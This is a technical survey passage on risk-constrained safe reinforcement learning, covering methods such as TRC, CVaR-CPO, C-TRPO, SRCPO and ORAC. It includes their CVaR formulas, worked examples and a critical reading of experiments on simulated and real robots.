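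Every episode helps to estimate $m$ and σ, so the estimate does not run short of data at small α, as it does in CPPO. But $k$ grows slowly, from 1.755 at α = 0.1 to 2.67 at α = 0.01, and real tails can be much heavier. With the same mean and standard deviation, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 could be as high as 50. Tangri and Calliess use this kind of worst case for their constraint.

To get σ, TRC learns the mean square of the future cost from each state. Let $V_C(s)$ be the expected future cost from state $s$ and $S(s)$ the expected square of that cost. If the current step costs $c$ and leads to state $s'$, then

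$$S(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[c^2+2\gamma\,c\,V_C(s')+\gamma^2S(s')\big]$$

Suppose a hard landing has a cost of 1, and the future cost after it has a mean of 4 and a mean square of 20, so its standard deviation is 2. Without discounting, the total cost including the landing has a mean of 5 and a mean square of 1 + 8 + 20 = 29. Its variance is 29 − 25 = 4, so the standard deviation is still 2, as it should be, because adding a certain cost doesn't change the spread.

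One network learns $V_C$ and another learns $S$. Each action then has two cost advantages, one for the mean and one for the mean square, and averages of these predict $\tilde m$ and $\tilde q$, the mean and mean square under a new policy. TRC's update is CPO's with a different constraint:

$$\tilde m+k\sqrt{\tilde q-\tilde m^2}\ \le\ \text{limit}$$

TRC replaces the left side of the constraint with a linear approximation and solves the problem as CPO does. If no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraint, it minimises the CVaR estimate.

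This constraint can allow a higher mean cost if the spread falls enough. In the example, the mean is 20 and the mean square is 20² + 10² = 500. If an update raises them to 20.5 and 510, the variance falls from 100 to 89.75 and CVaR falls from 37.55 to 37.13. Under CPO's constraint, the same update is a step in the wrong direction because the mean cost rises.

### The bound on CVaR

Kim and Oh prove that the new policy's CVaR is at most the estimate on the left side above plus an error term,

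$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}+\frac{k}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\cdot\frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{CVaR}}}{1+\gamma}\Big)D$$

Here $D$ is the largest total variation distance between the old and new action distributions in any state, $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ is the new policy's standard deviation, and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ is a worst-case error for the mean square. The first part is the CPO bound, which is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$ when γ = 0.99 and $D$ = 0.07.

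The second part has $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ in the denominator, so the bound gets looser as the policy's costs become more predictable, and predictable costs are what a CVaR constraint is supposed to encourage. This happens because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. An error of 4 in the variance changes a standard deviation of 10 to 10.2, but changes a standard deviation of 0 to 2.

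Like CPO, TRC drops the error term from its update and relies on the trust region to keep that term small. But TRC limits the average KL divergence, while $D$ is a maximum over all states, so the limit does not bound $D$. Setting δ = 0.01 therefore gives no finite bound on the worst violation. The theorem also bounds only the Gaussian formula for CVaR, so it doesn't bound the actual CVaR if the costs are not normally distributed.

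### Navigation in simulation and on a real robot

Kim and Oh tested TRC in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot had to reach a series of goals without entering any of eight randomly placed hazard areas. The robots were a point, a car and a four-legged "doggo". The doggo had a pretrained walking controller, so it only had to choose where to go. The cost rose smoothly as a robot approached a hazard, so the algorithms got a signal before a violation. The tail fraction was 0.125 and the CVaR limit was 0.025 per time step.

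Kim and Oh compared TRC with CPO, TRPO with a carried-over multiplier, CPPO, a CVaR policy gradient with a multiplier, and WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), which combines the Gaussian formula with a multiplier. They gave CPPO the same fixed cost limit as TRC instead of its usual moving floor on returns. For the two methods that limit expected cost, they tried limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 and reported the best result. They scored each method by its total reward divided by 1 plus the number of violations, and averaged the results over five training runs.

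| Method | Point: score | Point: violations per step (CVaR) | Car: score | Car: violations per step (CVaR) | Doggo: score | Doggo: violations per step (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9 | 0.003 (0.017) | 15.6 | 0.002 (0.016) | 11.1 | 0.004 (0.019) |
| CPO | 8.3 | 0.020 (0.058) | 12.9 | 0.011 (0.041) | 6.0 | 0.021 (0.056) |
| WCSAC | −0.2 | 0.016 (0.167) | 5.6 | 0.003 (0.067) | 10.5 | 0.001 (0.009) |
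| TRPO with multiplier | 6.1 | 0.022 (0.060) | 4.2 | 0.023 (0.102) | – | – |
| CVaR policy gradient | 0.0 | 0.026 (0.158) | −0.4 | 0.024 (0.135) | – | – |
| CPPO | −1.7 | 0.019 (0.124) | −1.2 | 0.006 (0.052) | – | – |

TRC has the best score on all three robots and is the only method below the CVaR limit on all of them. CPPO's negative scores mean it barely learned the task. Kim and Oh suspect that noisy CVaR estimates from sampled episodes destabilised both CPPO and the CVaR policy gradient, whose violation rates swung widely during training. That is plausible, but TRC also differs from CPPO in the size of its steps and in how it sets the multiplier. Testing PPO or TRPO with the Gaussian formula and a multiplier would separate these causes, but the table includes no such version.

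Kim and Oh calculated the CVaR values in brackets by putting the mean and variance of the violation counts into the Gaussian formula, not by averaging the worst eighth of the episodes. Violation counts are often zero with an occasional large value, so a normal distribution fits them poorly. The result shows that TRC had few violations with little spread, but not whether the worst episodes were worse than a normal distribution predicts.

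Kim and Oh trained policies in simulation for a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and then ran them on the real robot without further training. In simulation, hitting an obstacle ended the episode and added a cost equal to the number of steps left.

| Method | Reward | Violations per step (CVaR) | Collisions in 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.5 | 0.004 (0.024) | 0 |
| CPO | 3.2 | 0.276 (0.704) | 4 |
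| WCSAC | −0.6 | 0.000 (0.000) | 0 |

WCSAC avoided collisions but earned no reward. Kim and Oh attribute this to the overshoot seen in Lagrangian methods, triggered by violations early in training. Of the three, only TRC earned a good reward without collisions. Ten episodes are a small sample, though. A policy that crashes in a quarter of episodes would still complete ten without a crash about 6% of the time.

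The paper's headline figure, an average performance 1.93 times that of the second-best method, depends heavily on the Jackal test. The ratio is 3.91 for the Jackal and 1.55, 1.21 and 1.06 for the simulated robots, which average 1.27 on their own.

### Off-policy TRC

TRC is an on-policy method. Its predictions rely on the data coming from the current policy, so it discards its episodes after each update. In *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, Kim and Oh (2023) adapted TRC to reuse older episodes stored in a replay buffer, so that training takes fewer new steps.

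Old data cause a problem that on-policy TRC doesn't have. If the buffer holds episodes from when the hopper barely leaned forward, it contains few of the postures that the current policy visits, so predictions are poor even for a tiny policy change. Their accuracy depends on how far the new policy is from the policies that filled the buffer, and a limit on the latest step alone does not control that distance.

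In response, Kim and Oh replace the predictions of return, mean cost and mean square cost with versions designed for data from a buffer, and they adapt the trust region to keep the policy from drifting too far from the stored data. The CVaR formula stays the same, including the Gaussian assumption. At α = 1 the factor $k$ is 0 and only the mean cost remains, so the method also provides an off-policy version of CPO. Kim and Oh tested it on MuJoCo robots, in Safety Gym and on a real robot.

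If violations happen mostly while a policy is still learning, sample efficiency improves safety because fewer training steps mean fewer violations. But reusing data can also be hazardous, because a buffer full of cautious episodes may lead to underestimating the current policy's cost.

### CVaR-CPO: learning the whole cost distribution

*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) presents CVaR-CPO, which keeps the trust region and the CVaR constraint. It learns the distribution of costs and calculates CVaR from its quantiles, rather than assuming that the distribution is normal.

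Quantile methods usually have a network that outputs several numbers for each state instead of one. With ten outputs, the first is roughly an estimate of the average of the lowest tenth of future costs, and the last of the highest tenth. CVaR at α = 0.1 is then the last output, and at α = 0.2 it is the mean of the last two. For the earlier policy, which costs 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth, ten accurate outputs would be nine 10s and one 100. This gives the correct CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1, while the Gaussian formula gives 66.

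CVaR-CPO also adds the running total to the state, as the 2014 methods did. For a fixed cutoff η, $(C-\eta)^+/\alpha$ is then an ordinary cost incurred at the end of the episode. It therefore has advantages and a surrogate, which allow a trust-region step to include CVaR. Zhang and colleagues bound how much this CVaR-related performance can differ between two policies, and use the Lagrangian method to find the best update within the trust region.

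Small values of α remain difficult. The final cost contains the factor 1/α, so at α = 0.05 each unit of excess is multiplied by twenty, and a CPO-style error bound grows by the same factor. The network must also learn its highest quantiles from rare events. Pooling experience across states and updates helps, but it provides no data on catastrophes the robot has never experienced. Tangri and Calliess also object that quantile methods make the architecture more complex.

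Zhang and colleagues report that CVaR-CPO satisfied the safety constraints on their control tasks and performed comparably to most other safe methods. They therefore claim better control of the cost tail at a similar return. Tangri and Calliess later compared CVaR-CPO with PPO and CPPO under the same limit.

### C-TRPO: a trust region without unsafe policies

The cost limit does not affect a CPO update until the step would cross it, and CPO then picks a step whose predicted cost equals the limit. If the cost estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, about half of these updates end above the limit. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) attribute CPO's oscillation around the limit to these noisy estimates and to the constraint taking effect late. Their method, C-TRPO (constrained TRPO), limits expected cost rather than CVaR. It builds the limit into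 the measure of distance between policies, so that the trust region contains only policies whose predicted cost is within the limit.

C-TRPO adds a second divergence to the KL divergence, which grows as a policy uses up the slack. In the version that Milosevic and colleagues tested, the approximate trust region is

$$\tfrac12\,x^\top\Big(H+\frac{\beta}{\text{slack}}\,bb^\top\Big)x\ \le\ \delta$$

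where β is a positive weight, set to 1 in the experiments (it is unrelated to CPPO's floor). The extra term shrinks the region in the directions that change the cost, and shrinks it more as the slack decreases. As β approaches 0, the method turns into CPO. For the two-parameter example, with β = 1:

| Slack | CPO's step | Slack used | C-TRPO's step | Slack used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 71% | (0.41, 0.82) | 41% |
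| 0.2 | (0.20, 0.98) | 100% | (0.15, 0.93) | 77% |
| 0.05 | (0.05, 1.00) | 100% | (0.05, 0.98) | 93% |

C-TRPO starts steering away from the constraint limit while the policy is still well within it, and each step leaves some slack. With exact cost values and a safe starting policy, the ideal version of the method would never violate the constraint. The practical version uses predicted costs, so violations still occur. After a violation, it minimises cost alone until the expected cost is below 80% of the limit, which keeps the policy from hovering around the limit.

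Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight simulated tasks, with five training runs of 10 million steps each. Four tasks limit a robot's speed, and four involve navigation. They measured cost regret, which adds up the amount by which the expected cost exceeded its limit at each update.

| Task | Return: CPO | Return: C-TRPO | Regret: TRPO with multiplier | Regret: CPO | Regret: C-TRPO |
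|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant speed | 3107 | 3099 | 2774 | 1324 | 244 |
| Half-cheetah speed | 2824 | 2834 | 2547 | 1142 | 105 |
| Humanoid speed | 5570 | 5513 | 1110 | 117 | 186 |
| Hopper speed | 1696 | 1669 | 6076 | 3568 | 1056 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 1.1 | 1.0 | 10343 | 6067 | 6300 |
| Point, reaching goals | 20.4 | 20.9 | 4095 | 2532 | 2460 |
| Racecar, circling | 29.8 | 30.3 | 4890 | 2247 | 1466 |
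| Point, pushing a box | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2828 | 2701 | 2626 |

CPO had less regret than TRPO with a carried-over multiplier on all eight tasks, which supports the original case for computing a new multiplier at every update. C-TRPO reduced regret much further on three of the speed tasks with almost no loss of return, but made hardly any difference on three of the four navigation tasks. This is probably because speed is easy to predict from one step to the next, while contact with a hazard is rare and sudden. Milosevic and colleagues found that C-TRPO depends closely on accurate cost estimates.

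P3O, a simpler penalised policy-optimisation method that fixes its penalty weight in advance, did surprisingly well in the same test. Its regret was 11 on the ant, 0 on the humanoid and 14 on the hopper, with returns close to C-TRPO's. In the navigation tasks, its caution lowered its scores to 5.7 on the goal task and 0.9 on the racecar task, against 20.9 and 30.3 for C-TRPO.

None of these numbers measures the tail of the cost distribution. If the cost limit is 25, C-TRPO's trust region could still include the policy that costs 10 in nine episodes and 100 in the tenth, because its expected cost is 19. Milosevic and colleagues leave risk-sensitive versions to future work.

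## SRCPO and ORAC: avoiding poor local solutions

A policy can satisfy a CVaR constraint and still earn much less than the constraint allows. The Lagrangian policy gradients of 2014 and 2015 provably reach a local optimum, but that optimum may be an overly cautious policy that stays far below the risk limit. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to the mathematics of CVaR. Its method, SRCPO (spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization), searches over the cutoff η. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to over-cautious exploration, and its method, ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), changes how the robot collects data.

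### How a cutoff can trap training

Suppose a hopper pays a cost for hard landings, with a limit of 25 on the CVaR of the episode cost at α = 0.1, and can learn two gaits. The *brisk* gait earns a return of 100 and costs exactly 20 in every episode. The *timid* gait earns 60 and costs nothing in 19 episodes out of 20, but 40 in the twentieth. Both have a CVaR of 20, so both are allowed and brisk is better. During training, however, the algorithm sees only the value of $\eta+\mathbb{E}[(C-\eta)^+]/\alpha$ at its current cutoff:

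| Cutoff η | Brisk gait | Timid gait | Within the limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 20/0.1 = 200 | 0 + 2/0.1 = 20 | timid only |
| 20 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 20 + 1/0.1 = 30 | brisk only |

With a cutoff of 0, the brisk gait appears to exceed the limit eightfold, so training settles on the timid one. The cutoff then stays at 0 because that is the timid gait's VaR. Training is also likely to start with a cutoff near 0, since an untrained hopper has no hard landings yet.

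A method that moves in small steps can get stuck at a poor local solution even with a perfectly tuned cutoff. Suppose the policy uses the brisk gait in a share $p$ of its episodes and the timid gait in the rest. The true CVaR is 20 at $p=0$, passes the limit of 25 at about 3%, peaks at 29.5 near 5%, and does not fall back to 25 until 50%. Moving from timid to brisk by gradual mixing therefore means passing through policies that violate the limit. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for problems that never end. A policy that is the unique best choice at its own VaR has a lower CVaR than every sufficiently similar policy, but the proof does not cover very different ones.

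### Spectral risk measures

SRCPO handles a whole family of constraints that includes CVaR. A spectral risk measure sorts the outcomes from best to worst and takes a weighted average in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones:

$$R_\psi(C)=\int_0^1 F_C^{-1}(u)\,\psi(u)\,du$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at quantile $u$, and the spectrum ψ is non-negative and non-decreasing, and integrates to 1. CVaR sets ψ to 1/α on the worst fraction α of episodes and to 0 elsewhere. With ten equally likely episodes, CVaR at α = 0.2 gives the two worst a weight of 50% each. The spectrum ψ(u) = 2u gives the best episode 1%, the next 3%, and so on up to 19% for the worst.

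A spectrum that rises in steps needs one cutoff per step, so CVaR, whose spectrum has a single step, needs only one. Kim and colleagues approximate smooth spectra with five levels and prove that the approximation error is at most proportional to 1 divided by the number of levels.

### The inner problem: the best policy for one cutoff

Like CVaR-CPO, SRCPO includes the accumulated cost in the state, so that for a fixed η the constraint $\eta+\mathbb{E}[(C-\eta)^+]/\alpha\le d$ limits an ordinary expected cost. It then defines a *risk value*, the expected final penalty $(C-\eta)^+/\alpha$ given the current state, and a *risk advantage*, how much an action raises that expectation (rescaled for discounting).

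Suppose η = 20 and α = 0.1, with no discounting, and the episode has accumulated a cost of 15 so far. One action adds exactly 5. Another adds nothing with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1. The second action has the lower mean cost, 1.5 against 5, but it overshoots the cutoff by 10 with probability 0.1, so its expected penalty is 0.1 × 10/0.1 = 10. The first has no penalty because it never overshoots.

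Risk advantages predict how the left side of the constraint changes between two policies in the same way that ordinary advantages predict the change in return, so trust-region methods apply. No such identity holds for CVaR itself, because its best cutoff changes with the policy.

While the constraints hold, SRCPO follows the reward gradient with at most a small weight on cost. When a constraint is violated, it mainly reduces the violation. Kim and colleagues prove that SRCPO converges to the *globally* best policy for the given cutoff. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, where the state includes the cost so far, and a policy with a separate parameter for each state-action pair. It also assumes that at least one policy satisfies all the constraints by a positive margin.

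The guaranteed convergence is very slow. After $T$ updates, the bounds on the average lost return and the average violation are both at least $20/((1-\gamma)^{2.5}\sqrt{T})$. At γ = 0.99, with rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, it takes at least 4 trillion updates to bring both bounds down to 1.

### The outer problem: the best cutoff

As with a floor on returns, a policy satisfies the CVaR constraint if it passes at one or more cutoffs. Every allowed policy also passes at the cutoff equal to its own VaR. The best constrained policy is therefore the best one found across all cutoffs, which in the example is the brisk gait, found at a cutoff of 20.

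With one CVaR constraint, a user could try a grid of cutoffs, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of cutoffs. Gradient updates to η could get stuck in a poor local solution. SRCPO instead keeps a probability distribution over cutoffs, the *sampler*, and trains a policy for each. A cutoff's score is the return of its current policy minus a large multiple of any constraint violation, and the sampler moves probability towards cutoffs with high scores.

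With finitely many cutoffs, each update changes the log-odds between two of them by the step size times the difference in their scores. If the brisk gait scores 100 at cutoff 20 and the timid one 60 at cutoff 0, a step size of 0.01 shifts the log-odds by 0.4, and ten updates multiply the odds by $e^4\approx55$. Cutoff 0 may lead at first because the timid gait is easier to learn, but it loses that lead as the policies for all cutoffs keep improving. Kim and colleagues prove that the sampler ends up sampling only optimal cutoffs, and they describe SRCPO as the first algorithm for risk-constrained learning with guaranteed convergence to an optimum.

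None of this covers neural networks or continuous states. The practical version uses one network for all cutoffs, with η as an extra input, and draws a cutoff at the start of each episode. It also loses much of the global search, because the sampler is a truncated normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 0.05, while cutoffs can range from 0 to 100 when γ = 0.99 and a step costs at most 1. Unless the code rescales the cutoffs, nearly all draws fall within 0.15 of the current mean. The search would then compare a cutoff of 0 with 0.1 but never with 20, so it could get stuck much as a gradient-based search can.

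### SRCPO's experiments

Kim and colleagues tested SRCPO on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, in which a point or a car had to reach goals or press buttons without hitting obstacles. In two further tasks, a two-legged and a four-legged robot had to track a target velocity under constraints on body tilt, body height and the timing of foot contacts. They set the tail fraction to 0.25 and trained each method five times.

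The baselines included CPPO, CVaR-CPO and WCSAC. SDAC is a trust-region method that, like TRC, assumes normally distributed costs. SDPO is the method from *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. The times are for the point robot's goal task.

| Method | How it estimates CVaR | New steps per update | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCPO | sampled cutoffs | 1,000 | 9 h 52 min |
| CPPO | one cutoff | 5,000 | 6 h 17 min |
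| CVaR-CPO | one cutoff | 5,000 | 4 h 44 min |
| SDAC | normal distribution | 1,000 | 8 h 46 min |
| SDPO | average of per-state CVaRs | 5,000 | 6 h 51 min |
| WCSAC | average of per-state CVaRs | 100 | 14 h 18 min |

On all six tasks, SRCPO earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed below the cost thresholds. WCSAC earned more in navigation but exceeded the thresholds. Kim and colleagues explain that averaging the CVaRs of separate states understates the overall CVaR. If half the starting states always lead to a cost of 0 and half to a cost of 40, the average of their CVaRs is 20, but each episode in the worst quarter costs 40.

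The SRCPO paper suggests that SRCPO performed best because it is the only method that guarantees optimality. The experiments can't show this, because the guarantee doesn't apply to the networks they trained. They also left the accumulated cost out of the inputs to be fair to the other methods, although the theory depends on it. SRCPO made five times as many updates per new step as CPPO and CVaR-CPO and reused old data, and these differences alone could explain a lead over them. SDAC had the same update schedule, so it is the closest comparison, but it estimates risk differently. Testing a version of SRCPO with a single adjustable cutoff would have isolated the effect of the search.

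The size of the lead is also hard to judge because the results appear only as curves. In the navigation plots, the shaded bands show a fifth of a standard deviation, which is less than half the standard error for five runs. The cost curves show average cost per step, not CVaR, so a curve below the threshold does not establish that the CVaR constraint was met.

A separate test measured the tail of the cost distribution directly by running trained policies for 500 episodes on the point robot's goal task. With risk levels chosen to give similar cost rates, the gap between the 50th and 99th percentiles of cost was widest under the CVaR constraint and narrower under spectra that kept rising towards the worst case.

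### Over-cautious exploration

A policy can also get stuck because the algorithm never sees, or never learns from, anything better. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls one form of this "blindness to success". In the paper's Guarded Maze, a short path to the goal passes a spot where, in one episode out of five, a guard demands a payment averaging 32, twice the goal's reward of 16. A longer path avoids the guard and has a better CVaR.

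An algorithm that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 learns only from the worst 5% of episodes, which don't include successful trips along the long path. In the maze, up to 90% of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard, and all of these had the same low return. The CVaR gradient weights each tail episode by how far its return lies below VaR. Here those weights are all 0, so learning stops. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of episodes share the lowest return, an algorithm with 400 episodes per batch has less than one chance in ten million of escaping this plateau within a million updates. To avoid this, they start training at α = 1 and lower it gradually, while sampling dangerous conditions more often.

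The proof is about maximising CVaR. When CVaR is a constraint instead, the update still includes the gradient of the mean return, although this term has less influence as λ grows. McCarthy and colleagues found that a constrained algorithm could nevertheless get stuck in the maze.

### How ORAC explores

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) introduced the algorithm that got stuck. The algorithm extends soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that learns from stored experience and keeps its policy fairly random. A critic learns the distribution of future costs, and a multiplier weighs the CVaR of that distribution against reward. ORAC builds on the version in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), where the critic learns quantiles rather than just a mean and variance.

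ORAC trains its policy as WCSAC does but collects data with a second, more optimistic policy:

1. Several critics, starting from different random weights, estimate reward and cost. Where they have seen little data, they tend to disagree.
2. The exploration policy uses a high estimate of reward, the critics' mean *plus* a multiple of their standard deviation.
3. For cost, it takes the mean *minus* a multiple of the standard deviation at each quantile, and then the CVaR of these lowered quantiles.
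4. It shifts the average action in the direction that improves optimistic reward minus $\bar\lambda$ times optimistic CVaR. A setting that falls to 0 during training controls the size of the shift.

The weight $\bar\lambda$ keeps the limit $d$ in view. With $\hat Q_C$ for the optimistic CVaR,

$$\bar\lambda=\max\big(0,\ \lambda-(d-\hat Q_C)\big)$$

Suppose $d=10$, $\lambda=1.5$, and the critics' estimates of an untried action's CVaR have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. If ORAC subtracts one standard deviation, the optimistic CVaR is 9 and $\bar\lambda$ falls to 0.5, so the action looks safe enough to try. If all the estimates then converge to 12 with experience, $\bar\lambda$ rises to 3.5 and steers exploration away from the action. The robot may therefore exceed the limit while learning that the action is unsafe, and McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe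 exploration.

### Results in the maze

In McCarthy and colleagues' version of the maze, the short path has a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and the long path always has a cost of 4. The CVaR at α = 0.05 must not exceed 5. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7 but a CVaR of 20, so only the long path meets the limit. McCarthy and colleagues ran each method ten times per setting, with 500,000 steps per run.

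| Chance of a guard | Method | Runs that found the long path | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | WCSAC | 6 of 10 | 308,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 10 of 10 | 230,000 |
| 10% | WCSAC | 3 of 10 | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 8 of 10 | 263,000 |

Soft actor-critic with a limit on expected cost always took the short path. Across both settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Since ORAC changes only how the data are collected, this difference is direct evidence that poor exploration caused many of WCSAC's failures.

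The evidence that ORAC learns faster is weaker, because the averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the failed runs, WCSAC's average at 15% works out at 180,000 steps, fewer than ORAC's 230,000. McCarthy and colleagues also had to add a small bonus in one corner of the maze to encourage agents to explore the long path, so optimism alone did not solve the exploration problem.

They also tried WCSAC with SRCPO's treatment of CVaR, and it never found the solution. They suspect that this treatment makes optimisation harder, and the trap from the two-gait example may be part of the reason. At a cutoff of 0, the long path has a constraint value of 4/0.05 = 80, against a limit of 5. It meets the limit only if the cutoff is between about 3.95 and 5.

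### Results in navigation and building control

In Safety Gymnasium, SRCPO's treatment did help. McCarthy and colleagues compared it with WCSAC's own estimate of CVaR over five runs, with a limit of 10 and α = 0.5:

| Task | WCSAC's own estimate: reward | CVaR | SRCPO's treatment: reward | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 34.9 ± 0.5 | 14.3 ± 4.2 | 33.9 ± 0.5 | 9.0 ± 1.6 |
| Pressing buttons | 16.2 ± 4.9 | 25.8 ± 5.7 | 14.6 ± 3.5 | 13.0 ± 4.4 |

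CVaR fell by more than a third on the first task and by half on the second, and reward fell slightly. These results support SRCPO as a way to enforce the limit, but not the claim that it escapes over-cautious solutions, because escaping them would raise reward.

McCarthy and colleagues then used SRCPO's treatment in both WCSAC and ORAC for the main comparison, with ten runs each. The CVaR columns use the same α as training.

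| Task and α | WCSAC: reward | CVaR | ORAC: reward | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| Goals, 0.25 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
| Buttons, 0.5 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| Buttons, 0.25 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

If the ranges are standard deviations over runs, every difference in reward is within one standard error. The most notable result is on the button task at α = 0.5, where only ORAC's average met the limit, but this depends on its two optimism levels. McCarthy and colleagues tried five combinations of them on this task, and only the one in the table gave a CVaR below 10.

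The last task is CityLearn, a simulated building where a battery has to keep the temperature comfortable through random power cuts. At α = 0.05, WCSAC and ORAC both met the CVaR limit of 720, at 700 and 703. ORAC earned a reward of −1299 and WCSAC −1418, a gap of 2.8 standard errors. This is the best evidence outside the maze that optimism helps, but the algorithm without a CVaR constraint earned −606, so ORAC recovered only a small part of the reward lost to the constraint.

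### Later tests of optimism

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tested ORAC's exploration in simulated driving, using their own critics. While learning to overtake, the car had 3,215 collisions or off-road events, about twice as many as with ordinary soft actor-critic and a multiplier (1,570). In 2,000 test drives, the trained policy failed to finish in time 887 times. Their own method, COX-Q, also explores optimistically but avoids directions in which reward and cost conflict. It never ran out of time and had almost the same number of collisions (99 against 97). The policy trained with ORAC's exploration therefore became over-cautious despite exploring optimistically, although each method had a single training run, so the exact numbers may not repeat.

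In navigation, turning off optimistic exploration made little difference. Li and colleagues found that costs there are so rare that the critics underestimate them early on, and they consider this a bigger obstacle than exploration. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) similarly argues that WCSAC's penalty stays too small while the critic underestimates the tail, because the multiplier relies on the critic's risk estimate.

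Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, adapted ORAC and tested its parts separately. On the half-cheetah and the hopper, the adapted method brought the worst tenth of episodes within a cost budget of 25 at a good return. A version without optimistic exploration did the same, as did plain multiplier methods trained with a lower budget. On the standard goal task, when they tightened four other kinds of constraint, return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130.

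Their explanation is that tail control works where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding, as the walking robots could but the navigation policies could not. McCarthy and colleagues did get high rewards with a low CVaR on the goal task, but they used episodes of 400 steps instead of 1,000, longer time steps and a less extreme tail fraction. Safe and rewarding policies therefore exist in at least that easier version, and WCSAC found them almost as well as ORAC did.

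## Constraining risk at each time step with an adjusted reward (2025)

Whole-episode CVaR is hard to estimate because a batch contains few episodes. It also makes the best action depend on the reward or cost so far. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by limiting the CVaR of a quantity measured at single time steps, such as the hopper's speed. The method changes only the reward, so ordinary PPO can train the policy. But the constraint does not distinguish between bad steps spread over many episodes and bad steps concentrated in one.

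### Optimised certainty equivalents

The theory covers a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. The optimised certainty equivalent (OCE) of a random outcome $X$ is

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(X)=\max_\eta\big\{\eta+\mathbb{E}[u(X-\eta)]\big\}$$

One way to read this is that a person can take a fixed amount $\eta$ out of an uncertain outcome $X$ in advance and values the remainder $X-\eta$ with a utility function $u$. The OCE is the total value under the best choice of $\eta$.

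*Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* follows Ben-Tal and Teboulle in requiring $u$ to be concave and nondecreasing, with $u(0)=0$ and a slope of 1 at 0. If $u$ has a kink at 0, 1 only has to lie between the left and right slopes there.

With $u(x)=x$, the OCE is the mean. CVaR comes from

$$u(x)=-\frac{1}{\alpha}(-x)^+$$

which gives no value to a surplus and charges 1/α for each unit of shortfall. The slopes on either side of 0 are 1/α and 0, so the condition holds. Putting this $u$ into the definition gives $\eta-\mathbb{E}[(\eta-X)^+]/\alpha$, the familiar CVaR formula, and η is the cutoff. For a fixed cutoff, every OCE is an ordinary average, and the rest of the method relies on this.

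### From episodes to time steps

Suppose someone picks a random time step from the hopper's episodes and records the speed $v$. The constraint limits the mean of the fastest fraction α of such speeds:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(v)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}\big[(v-\eta)^+\big]\Big\}\le d$$

Measuring risk at each step gives 1,000 samples from an episode of 1,000 steps instead of one, although neighbouring steps are far from independent. In *Algorithms for Reward-based Coherent Risk Measures in Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Bonetti (2022) had already maximised a per-step CVaR of rewards, without constraints. Bonetti used a per-step measure because risk measures on the whole return can miss short shocks.

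The formal version samples step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which favours early steps. At γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps have half of the weight, and those after step 500 have 0.7%. Lee and colleagues point out that the constraint becomes sensitive to rare events far in the future as α approaches 0. At α = 0.3, the value in their experiments, the second half of a 1,000-step episode makes up at most about 2% of the tail.

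### The adjusted reward

For a fixed cutoff, the violation is an average over time steps, so each step can carry its own share of the penalty. Subtracting λ times that share from the reward gives

$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\lambda\Big(\eta+\frac1\alpha(v_t-\eta)^+-d\Big)$$

For example, let the speed limit be $d=0.74$, with α = 0.3, η = 0.6 and λ = 2:

| Speed | Excess over the cutoff | Change in reward |
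|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.72 |

A speed of 0.7 lowers the reward even though it is below the limit, because the penalty starts at the cutoff, while the limit applies to the average speed over the fast steps.
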